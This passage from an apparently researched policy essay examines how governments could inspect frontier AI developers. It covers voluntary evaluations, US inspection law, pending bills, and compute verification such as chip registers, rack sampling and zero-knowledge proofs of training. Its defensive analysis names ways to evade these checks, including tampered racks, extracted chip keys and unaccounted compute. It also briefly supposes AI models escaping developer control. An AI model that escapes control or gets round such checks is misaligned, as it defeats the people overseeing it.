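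METR's work at Anthropic shows that an open-ended evaluation can be useful even without a declared figure to check, although redactions prevented much of the sharing that Cotra hopes for. But some promises are definite enough to verify now. For example, an evaluator with inside access could confirm that Anthropic had not begun pretraining its next model before January, even if nobody had agreed on how to measure the risk of losing control.

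The two voluntary schemes have the weakest consequences. METR's finding that Anthropic might have crossed its own warning threshold didn't oblige the company to do anything. Anthropic announced its training delay less than four weeks later, but Amodei had been calling for slower progress since September, so METR may have had little to do with it.

### Does a long invitation beat a short right to enter?

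Deep voluntary access is useful because it gives outsiders time to understand what they are looking at. METR's team spent roughly 137 working days on its assessment (two and a half people for eleven weeks), while four chemical inspectors who stay at a plant for the full 96 hours spend a combined 16. METR needed the extra time because it had no list of forbidden substances to test for and had to work out which of Anthropic's numbers were meaningful.

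Employees probably also speak more freely to evaluators their company has invited. An engineer whose employer has asked everyone to treat the evaluators as colleagues may mention a worry over lunch, but might refer them to a lawyer if they arrived with a legal order.

METR's findings depended on access as well as time. An inspector with a legal right to see the private version of the August risk report could have asked for it on the first morning. METR saw it because Anthropic chose to share it, along with the rest of the data. Evaluators who depend on a company's invitation can't easily tell whether the company has left something out.

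The bigger weakness is that companies with something to hide don't have to invite evaluators in. Suppose a company is hiding a serious problem. Embedded evaluators would find it nine times out of ten if they got in, while a short compulsory inspection would find it only three times out of ten. The embedded evaluators are more likely to find the problem only if the chance that the company invites them is more than one in three. A company that knows about its problem might well refuse, or invite them to look at something else.

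Voluntary access is better for learning how cooperative companies work than for catching companies that refuse to cooperate. That knowledge is still valuable because future inspectors will need to know which records to request and what normal research looks like.

Government inspection can be both thorough and compulsory. Bank supervisors, for example, work on site and get to know the business well, and the bank can't make them leave. Some proposed laws would give evaluators at AI companies a similar position.

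## When can a government inspect a company without its consent?

A government can inspect a company against its will if a law authorises the inspection and the inspectors respect the constitution. In the United States they usually need a warrant, but a judge can grant one without evidence of wrongdoing. American officials already inspect private laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens and work inside the largest banks. Congress hasn't passed a comparable law for AI companies. The European Union has one, but the European Commission could enforce it against the makers of the most capable models only from August 2026.

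### What an American inspector needs

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. In 1975 a federal workplace safety inspector asked to see the working areas of Barlow's, a plumbing and electrical firm in Idaho. Nobody had complained about the firm. The owner, Bill Barlow, asked for a warrant, which the inspector didn't have because the safety statute didn't require one. In Marshall v. Barlow's (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that the inspector needed a warrant.

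The Court also made the warrant easy to get. Police who want to search a building need probable cause, or good reason to expect evidence of a crime. A safety inspector can instead show that the business was selected under a neutral plan, such as one that divides inspections among industries by number of workers. The judge can issue this administrative warrant without telling the company, so the inspector can still arrive unannounced.

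Suppose Congress ordered yearly inspections, on randomly drawn dates, of every company that trains AI models above a certain size. If Cedar, the invented AI company, turned the inspectors away, they could show a judge the rule and the date drawn for Cedar, without having to suspect it of anything. An official who wanted to search Cedar because its chief executive had criticised the president would have no such neutral plan to show.

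Some industries get less protection from warrantless inspections. In 1982 police visited Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn without a warrant, asked for records he didn't have, and found stolen cars. In New York v. Burger (1987), the Supreme Court upheld the search because people who enter a closely regulated trade can expect little privacy. The Court allowed such inspections only if the government has a substantial interest in regulating the trade, they are necessary for the regulation to work, and the statute limits their time, place and scope well enough to replace a warrant.

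This exception is narrow. In 2015 the Court counted only four industries that it covered: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards. The Court refused to add hotels, partly because running a hotel poses no clear and significant risk to the public. Frontier AI companies might pose such a risk, but they have almost no history of regulation. Congress would be wise to plan on warrants, which take little effort to get. If inspectors fear that a company will delete files while they wait for a warrant, they can get one before they arrive.

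The Fourth Amendment would still apply if the government sent private evaluators instead of officials. In 1989 the Supreme Court applied it to drug tests that private railways gave their workers under federal rules.

The larger obstacle is the lack of a statute. A judge can't give an inspection warrant to an agency that has no power to inspect, and police can't get a criminal warrant to look for work that isn't a crime.

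### How American law admits foreign inspectors

A treaty can't override the Constitution, so Congress had to make the chemical weapons inspections described earlier comply with these rules. Under the law it passed in 1998, officials first ask the company for consent. If the company refuses, they need an administrative warrant for a routine inspection, or a criminal search warrant based on probable cause for a challenge inspection.

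That standard is hard to meet for a challenge inspection, the most urgent kind. Another government's accusation might not persuade a judge, and the evidence behind it might be too secret to show in court. An American company that was making nerve gas could therefore delay a challenge inspection more easily than a routine one. No court has had to deal with this problem, since no government has ever requested a challenge inspection.

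The 1998 law is better on trade secrets. A company like Alder can't keep inspectors out to protect a formula, but if the formula is stolen, it can sue the US government, because the foreign inspectors have immunity. The government can then try to recover the money. The law also provides for sanctions on foreign companies and governments that profit from the theft.

Compensation would solve less of the problem for AI. A stolen training method could be worth billions, and paying Cedar for it wouldn't stop the thief from using it to build a dangerous model sooner. Inspectors of AI companies would need stronger security as well as insurance against leaks.

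### Laboratories that hold listed pathogens

The United States has inspected private biological laboratories for more than twenty years, so the drug industry's resistance to the BWC protocol looks less like a matter of principle. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers several dozen pathogens and toxins, including anthrax, plague and Ebola. Congress greatly strengthened the program's controls in 2002, after the anthrax letters.

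A university, company or government laboratory must register before it can hold a listed agent, and the FBI screens everyone who will have access. Registered organisations must keep an inventory, write plans for security and accidents, and let inspectors visit and copy records without notice. Registration lasts up to three years, and inspectors normally visit before renewing it. In recent years somewhat more than 200 organisations have been registered, few enough for a small inspectorate to know them all. Anyone who knowingly holds a listed agent without registering can go to prison.

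Inspectors seldom need to enter by force, because a laboratory that refuses them can lose the registration it needs to work on listed agents. In 2007 the CDC halted all research on these agents at Texas A&M University, which had failed to report that a worker had caught brucellosis, and the university later paid a $1 million penalty. But the CDC learned of the infection only after an activist group had obtained the records.

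Inspectors also missed a mistake at Dugway Proving Ground, the Army's test site in Utah. For about a decade, Dugway sent out anthrax that its staff believed they had killed. Some of it was still alive and had reached nearly 200 laboratories by 2015, when a private company in Maryland noticed bacteria growing. Another weakness is that the CDC and the Department of Agriculture, which run the programme, have laboratories of their own in it. Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, warned in 2017 that the programme was not structurally independent.

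The biggest gap in federal biosafety inspection is that inspectors may never visit a privately funded laboratory that works only on pathogens outside the select agent list. In December 2022 a city official in Reedley, California, found an unlicensed laboratory that select agent inspectors had no reason to know existed. The official had noticed a garden hose running into a supposedly empty warehouse, and inside were about a thousand mice and samples labelled as HIV, malaria and other diseases.

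An AI law could copy the registration rule by making inspection a condition of training large models. The law would need a better way to define which models it covers, since nobody can list dangerous models by name before companies build them.

### Examiners inside banks

Amodei cites bank supervision as a precedent for the embedded evaluators he wants at AI companies. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, keeps teams of examiners at the largest ones all year. They can examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The bank can't choose its examiners or decline a visit.

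The arrangement deals with several problems that the voluntary evaluators face. Banks pay for their own supervision, but the government sets the fees, so examiners don't have to please the banks to get paid. A bank can show examiners legally privileged documents without giving up the privilege against anyone else. Senior examiners must wait a year before taking a job at a bank they have supervised. This partly addresses Karpf's worry that evaluators will hope for jobs at the companies they check, though a year isn't very long.

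Examiners still miss things. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on trades in London while dozens of government examiners were working at the bank. Someone also has to be willing to act on what inspectors report, which is harder when a company is growing fast and everyone is pleased with it. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, Federal Reserve supervisors had 31 open findings about its weaknesses but hadn't made the bank fix them in time.

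Bank examiners' findings are also confidential, so the public mostly learns about them after a disaster. Outsiders learn more about Anthropic from METR's redacted reports than they would normally learn about a healthy bank.

### What the European Union can demand

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations. These developers must assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began on 2 August 2026.

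The Commission can demand documents and information. If these are insufficient, or if its scientific advisers raise an alert, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so, and can require access to the source code. It can then order the company to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability on the European market, or withdraw it. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

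These provisions don't let officials enter a developer's offices. They also apply to models that a company puts on the European market, so they could be hard to use for a model that it keeps for its own research. The Commission has had these powers for only four months and doesn't seem to have fined a frontier company yet.

A power to demand documents is much less useful if officials don't know that anything has happened, and companies may not tell them. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages, and hasn't said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks this may be partly because the scope of the reporting duty is unclear.

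### What American states require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar rules but requires incident reports within 72 hours and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Lawfare notes that both laws exempt companies with annual revenue below $500 million.

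Neither state sends inspectors into a company. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, but must first learn of it. IAPP's *A view from DC* explains that Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring independent audits.

California relies partly on employees to expose violations. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage safety risks if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns. Only the state's general whistleblower law protects other employees. New York's act adds no whistleblower protection beyond that in the state's labour law. In the EU, the general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

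California's special protection is so narrow that a forbidden project could well go unreported. In the earlier example, 50 people know about such a project and each has a 5% chance of reporting it, which gives a 92% chance that somebody does. If only ten of them work in safety and the other 40 keep quiet for fear of losing their jobs, the chance falls to about 40%. Protecting everyone in the company would cost very little more.

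Florida is seeking to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A state that won such a case could stop a project without an inspectorate, but a judge would have to decide what guardrails are adequate.

### Who could enter under the federal proposals

The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026. Anthropic has circulated a weaker draft, which Politico published in October, and Amodei set out five principles for a law in November. The table compares these proposals with the EU's existing law.

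| | Who examines the company | When | Who can stop a project |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | The Commission, or experts it appoints | When documents aren't enough, or scientific advisers raise an alert | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model from the European market |
| **FRONTIER Act** | A licensed private verifier that the company hires | Continuously, with a report at least every six months | The Secretary of Commerce, for up to 90 days at a time |
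| **Anthropic's draft** | A private evaluator that registers with the Commerce Department | Periodically | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks it to |
| **Amodei's principles** | Government agencies or licensed testers, plus embedded evaluators | Mandatory tests of frontier models, and ongoing access for the evaluators | The government, through a defined administrative process |

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Trahan's office explains how the FRONTIER Act sorts developers by size. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on it and disclose critical safety incidents. Large developers would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. Only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, roughly five in all, would have to hire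 a verifier.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the company to give the verifier access to unredacted records, staff and systems on request. The company could impose narrow rules to protect trade secrets, but the verifier would have to describe any important limit on its access. The verifier would send each report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company couldn't soften it first. A new Under Secretary of Commerce could order an extra assessment at any time, for example after an accident.

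The company would publish a redacted version. If officials thought it had hidden too much, the Under Secretary could read the full report privately and rule on the redactions. That would be a much better way to settle the dispute over METR's report on Anthropic, where members of Parliament could only ask the company to change its mind.

A company that refused access would face fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. A year of refusal could cost $365 million for a single violation, less than 0.5% of the $81 billion that Anthropic raised in November. A rich company might pay that to keep a secret. But the Attorney General could also ask a court to order access, and executives who defied the order would risk being held in contempt.

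The bill's most important section would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of any frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A provisional order could last 45 days and a final one 90, and the Secretary would need new findings to renew it. The company could demand a quick hearing and go to court. Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation would be a crime.

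This could stop a particular emergency, but it wouldn't slow a race. If models gradually take over AI research, the danger may not be clearly imminent until it is too late to prevent. The verifiers' ordinary test is also lenient, since a model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That test makes sense for damaging accidents, but it gives verifiers little guidance on a small risk of human extinction, because people disagree enormously about how to weigh that risk.

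### Safety advocates' objections

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post from the Canary Institute, welcomes the FRONTIER Act but objects that the government would have no power to subpoena documents or investigate incidents. It contrasts this with aviation, where crash investigators can demand evidence. The criticism is a little too strong for the largest developers, because the government could order their verifiers to investigate. It is fair for smaller companies, because one could train a dangerous model and submit a report with little detail, and no official would have a clear right to see more.

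The Canary Institute also points out that the bill lacks the whistleblower protections included in an earlier draft and provides no money for the new office. The Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold that defines a frontier model but not lower it, which is backwards because better methods let developers get the same ability from less computing.

Anthropic's draft drew much harsher criticism. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a similar threshold for harm and a similar rule requiring evaluators to report an imminent danger within 72 hours. The draft would let AI companies pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

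But the evaluators would need no licence. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that they could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. He is probably right, because companies have every reason to choose the easier audit if both certificates have equal legal value.

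Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to make its own detailed case to a federal court to block a model. The judge would not defer to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a ban would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell the judge to weigh the harm of not blocking the model. The draft would also prevent state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

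Anthropic has some reason to want a judge involved. Hashim writes that a "capricious executive branch" had targeted the company, and an official with the power to close a project overnight could use it to punish a critic. The FRONTIER Act handles this better by letting the Secretary act first in an emergency, but requiring the Secretary to give reasons and justify the order afterwards. If a model is already escaping its developer's control, waiting a few weeks for litigation could do far more harm than a mistaken pause.

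Hashim says the draft has good rules on security and on the risks of automated AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic admitted that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's essay of 30 November is much closer to what the critics wanted. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out the principles:

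1. Companies assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or start using one internally. They disclose serious incidents and share sensitive details with evaluators or regulators.
2. Government agencies or licensed organisations test frontier models. The government can block a release, or internal training and use, if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
3. Every frontier company gives embedded evaluators roughly the access of an employee.
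4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, perhaps through a waiting period before a much more capable model can help to improve its successors.
5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

Amodei now accepts licensed testers and wants an administrative process for blocking models, whereas his company's October draft didn't require testers to be licensed and left a court to decide whether to block a model. He also wants states to be able to exceed federal requirements in most areas, and says that obeying federal law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with him on both points. The October draft and the leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, would both override state laws on frontier safety, so Amodei would now leave states more power than either would.

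The principles are still an outline. The third would make oversight of AI companies most like bank supervision, but Amodei doesn't settle who would choose the evaluators. If each company picked its own, the law would require access without ensuring that the evaluators were independent.

### What industry objects to, and what can pass

Industry critics attacked the audits before the FRONTIER Act was introduced. One, quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026), objected to the earlier draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and said its data-sharing rules could endanger trade secrets. Drug companies said much the same about the BWC protocol. The worry is reasonable, but the bill lets companies impose confidentiality rules. Its verifiers would also be licensed American organisations, whereas the protocol's visitors would have come from many countries.

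The Senate has done less than the House. In September, its negotiators drafted a bill that would have required AI companies to take reasonable care, let the government block unsafe models, and overridden state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

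On 29 September Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried to fast-track a bill for mandatory review of frontier models. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, reports that a Republican blocked it, which takes only one senator under that procedure. In July, Senator Warner's office (2026) had published a text that would set up an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board and provide for tests before a model's public release. It defines frontier models by how well they perform dangerous tasks, so a company couldn't avoid the tests by using less computing power. But if a planned release triggers the tests, a model kept inside the company might avoid them.

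President Trump signed the voluntary White House accord with AI executives on the same day. House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act is still in committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*, and will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless both houses pass it first. Democrats will then control both the House and the Senate, and their leaders say AI regulation is a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects Trump to veto anything they pass. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, which would require many Republican votes. The FRONTIER Act already has Republican sponsors, so it is a better starting point than a new bill from one party. Congress could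 add whistleblower protections and a government right to inspect without rewriting the rest.

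## What would inspectors of AI development measure?

Inspectors of AI development would mostly measure how many chips a company has, where they are and how much work they have done. They could start counting chips, visiting data centres and questioning staff now. Nobody can yet confirm what happened in a large training run without seeing the company's secrets, though some researchers think they could build tools to do this within a few years. Most of these methods work best on big projects, so their value depends on how long developing dangerous AI continues to require big projects.

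### Why start with chips?

Inspectors could track computing hardware more easily than training methods, because the code for a better method fits on a memory stick, while a data centre is too large to carry away. An H100, a high-end Nvidia chip, costs about $40,000, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, and the largest training runs use tens of thousands of such chips. Fewer than two dozen factories could produce advanced chips in 2023, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026).

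Computing is also easy to express as a number. Suppose a company trains a model on 100,000 chips for 90 days, which is 7,776,000 seconds. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, but spends much of its time waiting for data and achieves only 40% of that. The run uses

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations.

That is about three times the FRONTIER Act's threshold and 31 times the EU's. An inspector who knew only the number of chips, their top speed and the dates of the training run could work out that the run took at most 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations, without reading any code.

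Inspectors can use the same arithmetic to work out which chips they can ignore. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations, a limit the 100,000 chips would reach in about seven hours. The treaty would let anyone keep up to 16 chips outside monitored facilities, and 16 chips would need almost five years to reach the limit.

### Registers and supply chains

A chip register would give every advanced chip an identity number and record its owners from manufacture to disposal. Inspectors could look for differences between what factories had made and what companies declared. Ansari thinks a register needs engineering work but no new science. Customs records can already help analysts find smuggling routes.

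Even a good register could miss a lot of computing power. The AI Futures Project's plan for an agreement between the United States and China would track 98.5% of chips (*AI Futures Project Releases Plan A*, 2026). Out of every 10 million chips, the untracked 1.5% would be 150,000, more than the example run needs. These chips would probably be scattered among many owners, but a government could try to collect them.

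A register also has to cover customers, because a company in Shanghai can rent a chip in Singapore over the internet. ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to data centres that sell large amounts of computing to companies in China and other countries under American arms embargoes. American officials had been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major buyer of Nvidia chips, since 2024, as part of a wider inquiry into suspected diversion to China. Cloud companies already keep billing records that show how many chips each customer uses, but a customer can split its work among several providers so that none of them sees all of it.

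A chip's response time could also help prove its location. A server sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The weak point is that someone could extract the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies, then send signed replies from another place.

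### Site visits

Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could begin visiting data centres immediately if governments let them in. They would count the chips, compare the total with the declared number, and install cameras so that nobody could move chips out unnoticed.

Inspectors can check a random sample of racks instead of opening every one. Suppose a company has tampered with 1% of the racks at a very large site, perhaps by disabling monitoring devices. If inspectors check 300 racks at random, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one that was tampered with (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). For the same percentage of tampered racks, this chance hardly depends on the size of the site, so random checks are very efficient for big data centres.

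The result depends on how many racks the company has tampered with and how good the inspectors are. If the company tampers with only one rack in a thousand, the same 300 checks find a tampered rack 26% of the time, and inspectors need about 3,000 checks to reach 95%. If inspectors recognise tampering only half the time they see it, their chance of finding any in the original case falls to 78%. They must also keep their choice of racks secret until it is too late for the company to repair them.

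Inspectors learn nothing about undeclared sites from random checks at declared ones. A hidden site with 5,000 of the example chips, worth about $200 million, could perform 6.3 × 10²⁵ operations in a year. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to track chips from the factory rather than search for hidden sites, especially since a developer might split work on one model among several small sites.

Visits are also limited because an inspector standing next to a rack can see that it is running, but not whether it is answering customers' questions or training a new model.

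### Power and network traffic

Electricity use roughly indicates how much computing a site is doing. If each chip in the example draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the site needs 140 megawatts. That is hard to hide from the local power company, and infrared images may show the heat. Governments can use this method now, but only to find large computing sites. A weather simulation or a financial model can also keep thousands of chips busy, and Ansari found no published study of how often power readings would raise a false alarm.

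Combining power readings with data on network traffic and memory use gives a better idea of what chips are doing. Software trained on such measurements has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy when users were cooperative, but nobody has systematically tested it against people who disguise their work.

Limiting the network between chips may be easier than interpreting its traffic. Training a large model on many chips requires them to exchange enormous amounts of data, while inference (running a finished model to answer questions) requires much less. In *Article VII*, a treaty proposal with commentary, If Anyone Builds It suggests connecting chips with slow cables that allow inference but hinder training. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones outside. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology,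 and inspectors wouldn't have to see any code.

Better training methods are undermining the idea that slow cables between computers can prevent AI training. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on computers spread across continents. In one such project, INTELLECT-1, the computers synchronised only once every 38 minutes. A limit on cable speed that prevents training today might not do so in a few years.

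Governments could also agree to pause all training and check only that chips run approved models. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, explains that this is probably easier than checking that training stays within a limit, but it can't support an agreement that allows some training. Lui warns against relying on this method alone. The method also isn't ready to use. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* lists three safeguards, any one of which would convince its author that training had slowed substantially: accounting for more than 95% of a site's computation, wiping the chips' memory every few minutes, or rechecking outputs so closely that less than 0.01% of the outgoing capacity could carry hidden data. The author knew of no prototype that met any of these standards.

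### Devices on or near chips

A meter on each chip would measure computation much more directly. The H100 chip already has counters that record how many operations it performs. Engineers designed them for finding faults, and the owner can access them through the chip's software, so they are more useful for monitoring cooperative companies than for catching a hostile government.

A secure meter would take much longer. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop one, and that another four years would pass before enough chips had it. A quicker option is to put a separate guard processor beside the chip, inside a case that destroys the chip if someone opens it. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips.

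Besides counting, either device could block a chip from joining a large cluster, or shut the chip down when its licence expired. This would make the rules easier to enforce but harder to accept, because whoever issued the licences could turn off another country's computers. Inspectors who just want to check a limit would do better to ask for a device that can only count.

The bigger problem is trust in the device itself. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing the chemical impurities that control its electrical behaviour. They didn't add or move any parts, so even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to reveal the change. Neither the United States nor China would trust a meter made in the other's factories.

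Ansari replies that meters don't have to be unbreakable. Even a government with an excellent laboratory would struggle to alter thousands of chips one at a time, and random inspections would probably find some of the altered ones. This is a good answer to tampering after delivery, but a much weaker one to a secret flaw that the factory builds into every chip.

### Does the declared run match the work?

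Suppose Cedar, the invented AI company, says it used its 100,000 chips to serve customers for the whole 90 days. Inspectors can check this by compute accounting, which means listing everything the chips did and seeing whether enough time is left over for a forbidden run.

Inspectors would have to account for nearly all of the chips' working time. If they confirm what the chips did for 95% of it, the remaining 5% could have performed about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, enough to pass the EU's threshold. To rule out a run of 10²⁴ operations, they would have to account for about 99.7%. Compute accounting can therefore catch a company secretly training a frontier model much more easily than it can enforce a strict treaty.

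If Cedar declares a training run, inspectors can check it by repeating small parts. During training, Cedar regularly saves the model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) and records the data used between saves. Inspectors choose an interval between saves at random, start from the earlier weights, and repeat the training on the recorded data. If the records are accurate, they should end up with the later weights. If Cedar has divided the run into 10,000 intervals and lied about 1% of them, repeating 300 gives inspectors the same 95% chance of catching it and takes about 3% of the computing used in the original run.

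Repeating an honest run doesn't always give exactly the same results, because chips round their results and may add the same numbers in a different order. Inspectors have to allow small differences, which a cheat might exploit. *OVIG* (2026) proposes setting the allowance by measuring how much honest results vary. Companies could instead force their chips to do calculations in a fixed order. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) reports that this slowed training by 1.6% to 8.2% in tests on a small model.

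A match shows that Cedar did the declared work, but not that it did nothing else, so inspectors would still need to account for the rest of the chips' time. They would also need Cedar's weights and data to repeat the training, and Cedar has good reason not to hand these over.

### Checking a run without seeing the model

Under the 1987 missile treaty, American inspectors had to distinguish a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, from a permitted one, the SS-25, that looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes how experts built a detector that could tell them apart by the neutrons from their warheads. AI inspectors would want a similar test that answers one agreed question and reveals as little else as possible.

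Most designs rely on hashes, which are short codes that a computer calculates from files. Anyone who has a file can recalculate its hash, but in practice nobody can reconstruct a large file from its hash or find a different file with the same one. If Cedar gives inspectors the hash of its training data, it reveals nothing about the data but can't later pass off different data as the original.

Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, proposes a system that would work like this:

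1. A simple device on the data centre's network cables calculates hashes of all the traffic and sends only the hashes to the inspectors.
2. The company keeps the traffic, or a way to reproduce it exactly.
3. The inspectors later pick some hashes at random. The company puts the matching data into a sealed set of computers inside its own building.
4. The inspectors and the company each have a computer there that they trust. Both computers repeat the work and check whether it broke the rules.
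5. If the two agree, they release a short verdict. The company can see everything that leaves the building.

This avoids the problem of finding a chip that both sides trust. Both sides still have to inspect a few simple parts, such as the glass splitters that copy a light signal from one cable into two. Cankaya wants a system of existing parts that a government could install in weeks or months, preferably for less than 1% of the cost of the computers it monitors. But the design is a working draft, and Cankaya is asking experts to find its mistakes. One unsolved problem is what to do after a mismatch, which might come from cheating or from a cosmic ray that changed one digit.

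A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need for sealed computers. This kind of mathematical proof lets inspectors check that a calculation followed certain rules without learning the private data used in it. Under the plan by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, Cedar would publish hashes of its data, starting weights and model design before training, and hashes of intermediate results during training. An inspector would pick a step at random, and Cedar would have to prove that the design and data it had committed to produced those results. The proof could also include a running total of operations and fail if the total passed an agreed limit.

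The plan uses the same arithmetic as the rack inspection, but with many more checks. If 1% of the numbers in a result are wrong, checking 4,605 numbers at random has about a 10⁻²⁰ chance of missing every error. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their system would add $2 million to $10 million to the cost of a $100 million training run. Earlier methods would have made training roughly 500,000 times as expensive.

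These are estimates for a system that doesn't exist yet. In June 2026 Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues thought they could have a usable first version in about three years, but they listed 13 open problems. Zero-knowledge proofs of backpropagation, the calculation by which a model learns from its errors, don't yet work at a useful scale. The first version also wouldn't cover training across several data centres, models that use only some of their parts for each word, or reinforcement learning, which frontier companies rely on heavily.

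Existing chips offer a partial substitute called confidential computing. The chip runs a program in a protected area and signs a statement about what it ran, so an inspector can learn that Cedar's model took a particular safety test without seeing the model. In April 2026 Ansari judged this better suited to small tasks on a single chip than to a full frontier training run. Both sides must also trust the chip's manufacturer.

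David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, gives a non-expert's summary that seems right: the technical tools aren't ready, so a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and using inspectors and satellites to check that they stayed off. Better tools would let the data centres reopen for permitted work. This is a strong argument for funding the research now, since governments will sign a treaty much more readily if it doesn't switch off AI services their citizens use every day.

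### Interviews, whistleblowers and spies

The readiest methods involve asking people. A large secret training run needs engineers, electricians and managers, any of whom might reveal it. Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence as three of their six layers of verification, and think these could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation. The other three are security features inside chips, devices on network cables, and sensors that measure things like power use.

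Nobody knows how well the human methods would work against a determined state. A whistleblower programme may fail if the project is small and its staff are loyal or frightened. Interviewers can question engineers separately and look for contradictions, but well-prepared liars may go undetected. Spies do not need the other side's permission and may find an undeclared site, but their government may be unable to share the evidence. Western intelligence agencies missed most of the Soviet biological weapons programme, but a large data centre should be easier to find than a fermenter for growing pathogens.

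AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes combining these methods with very wide access. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies, where they would read internal messages, work logs and code, monitor the companies' chip use, and question employees. Inspectors could then enforce detailed rules, such as a ban on letting AI run its own research, without new technology. METR's access to Anthropic shows that a company can let outsiders in on roughly these terms, although METR isn't a foreign government.

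The obvious drawback is that Chinese inspectors would learn how American companies build their models, and American inspectors would learn how Chinese companies build theirs. AI Frontiers replies that AI companies' secrets already leak, and that governments could steal most of the rest. This is partly convincing, but theft takes time and often fails, whereas an inspector would see the material directly. If an agreement broke down, both countries might then use each other's best ideas to develop AI faster. The plan makes most sense if both governments are worried enough about AI to care more about stopping a secret project than about protecting their companies.

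Military projects would be even harder to inspect. A commenter on *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* points out that inspectors would have no access to a classified site. Another suggests making sure that such sites don't have enough AI chips to matter, which means that even the least technical plan depends on a reliable chip count.

### Could dangerous work become too small to find?

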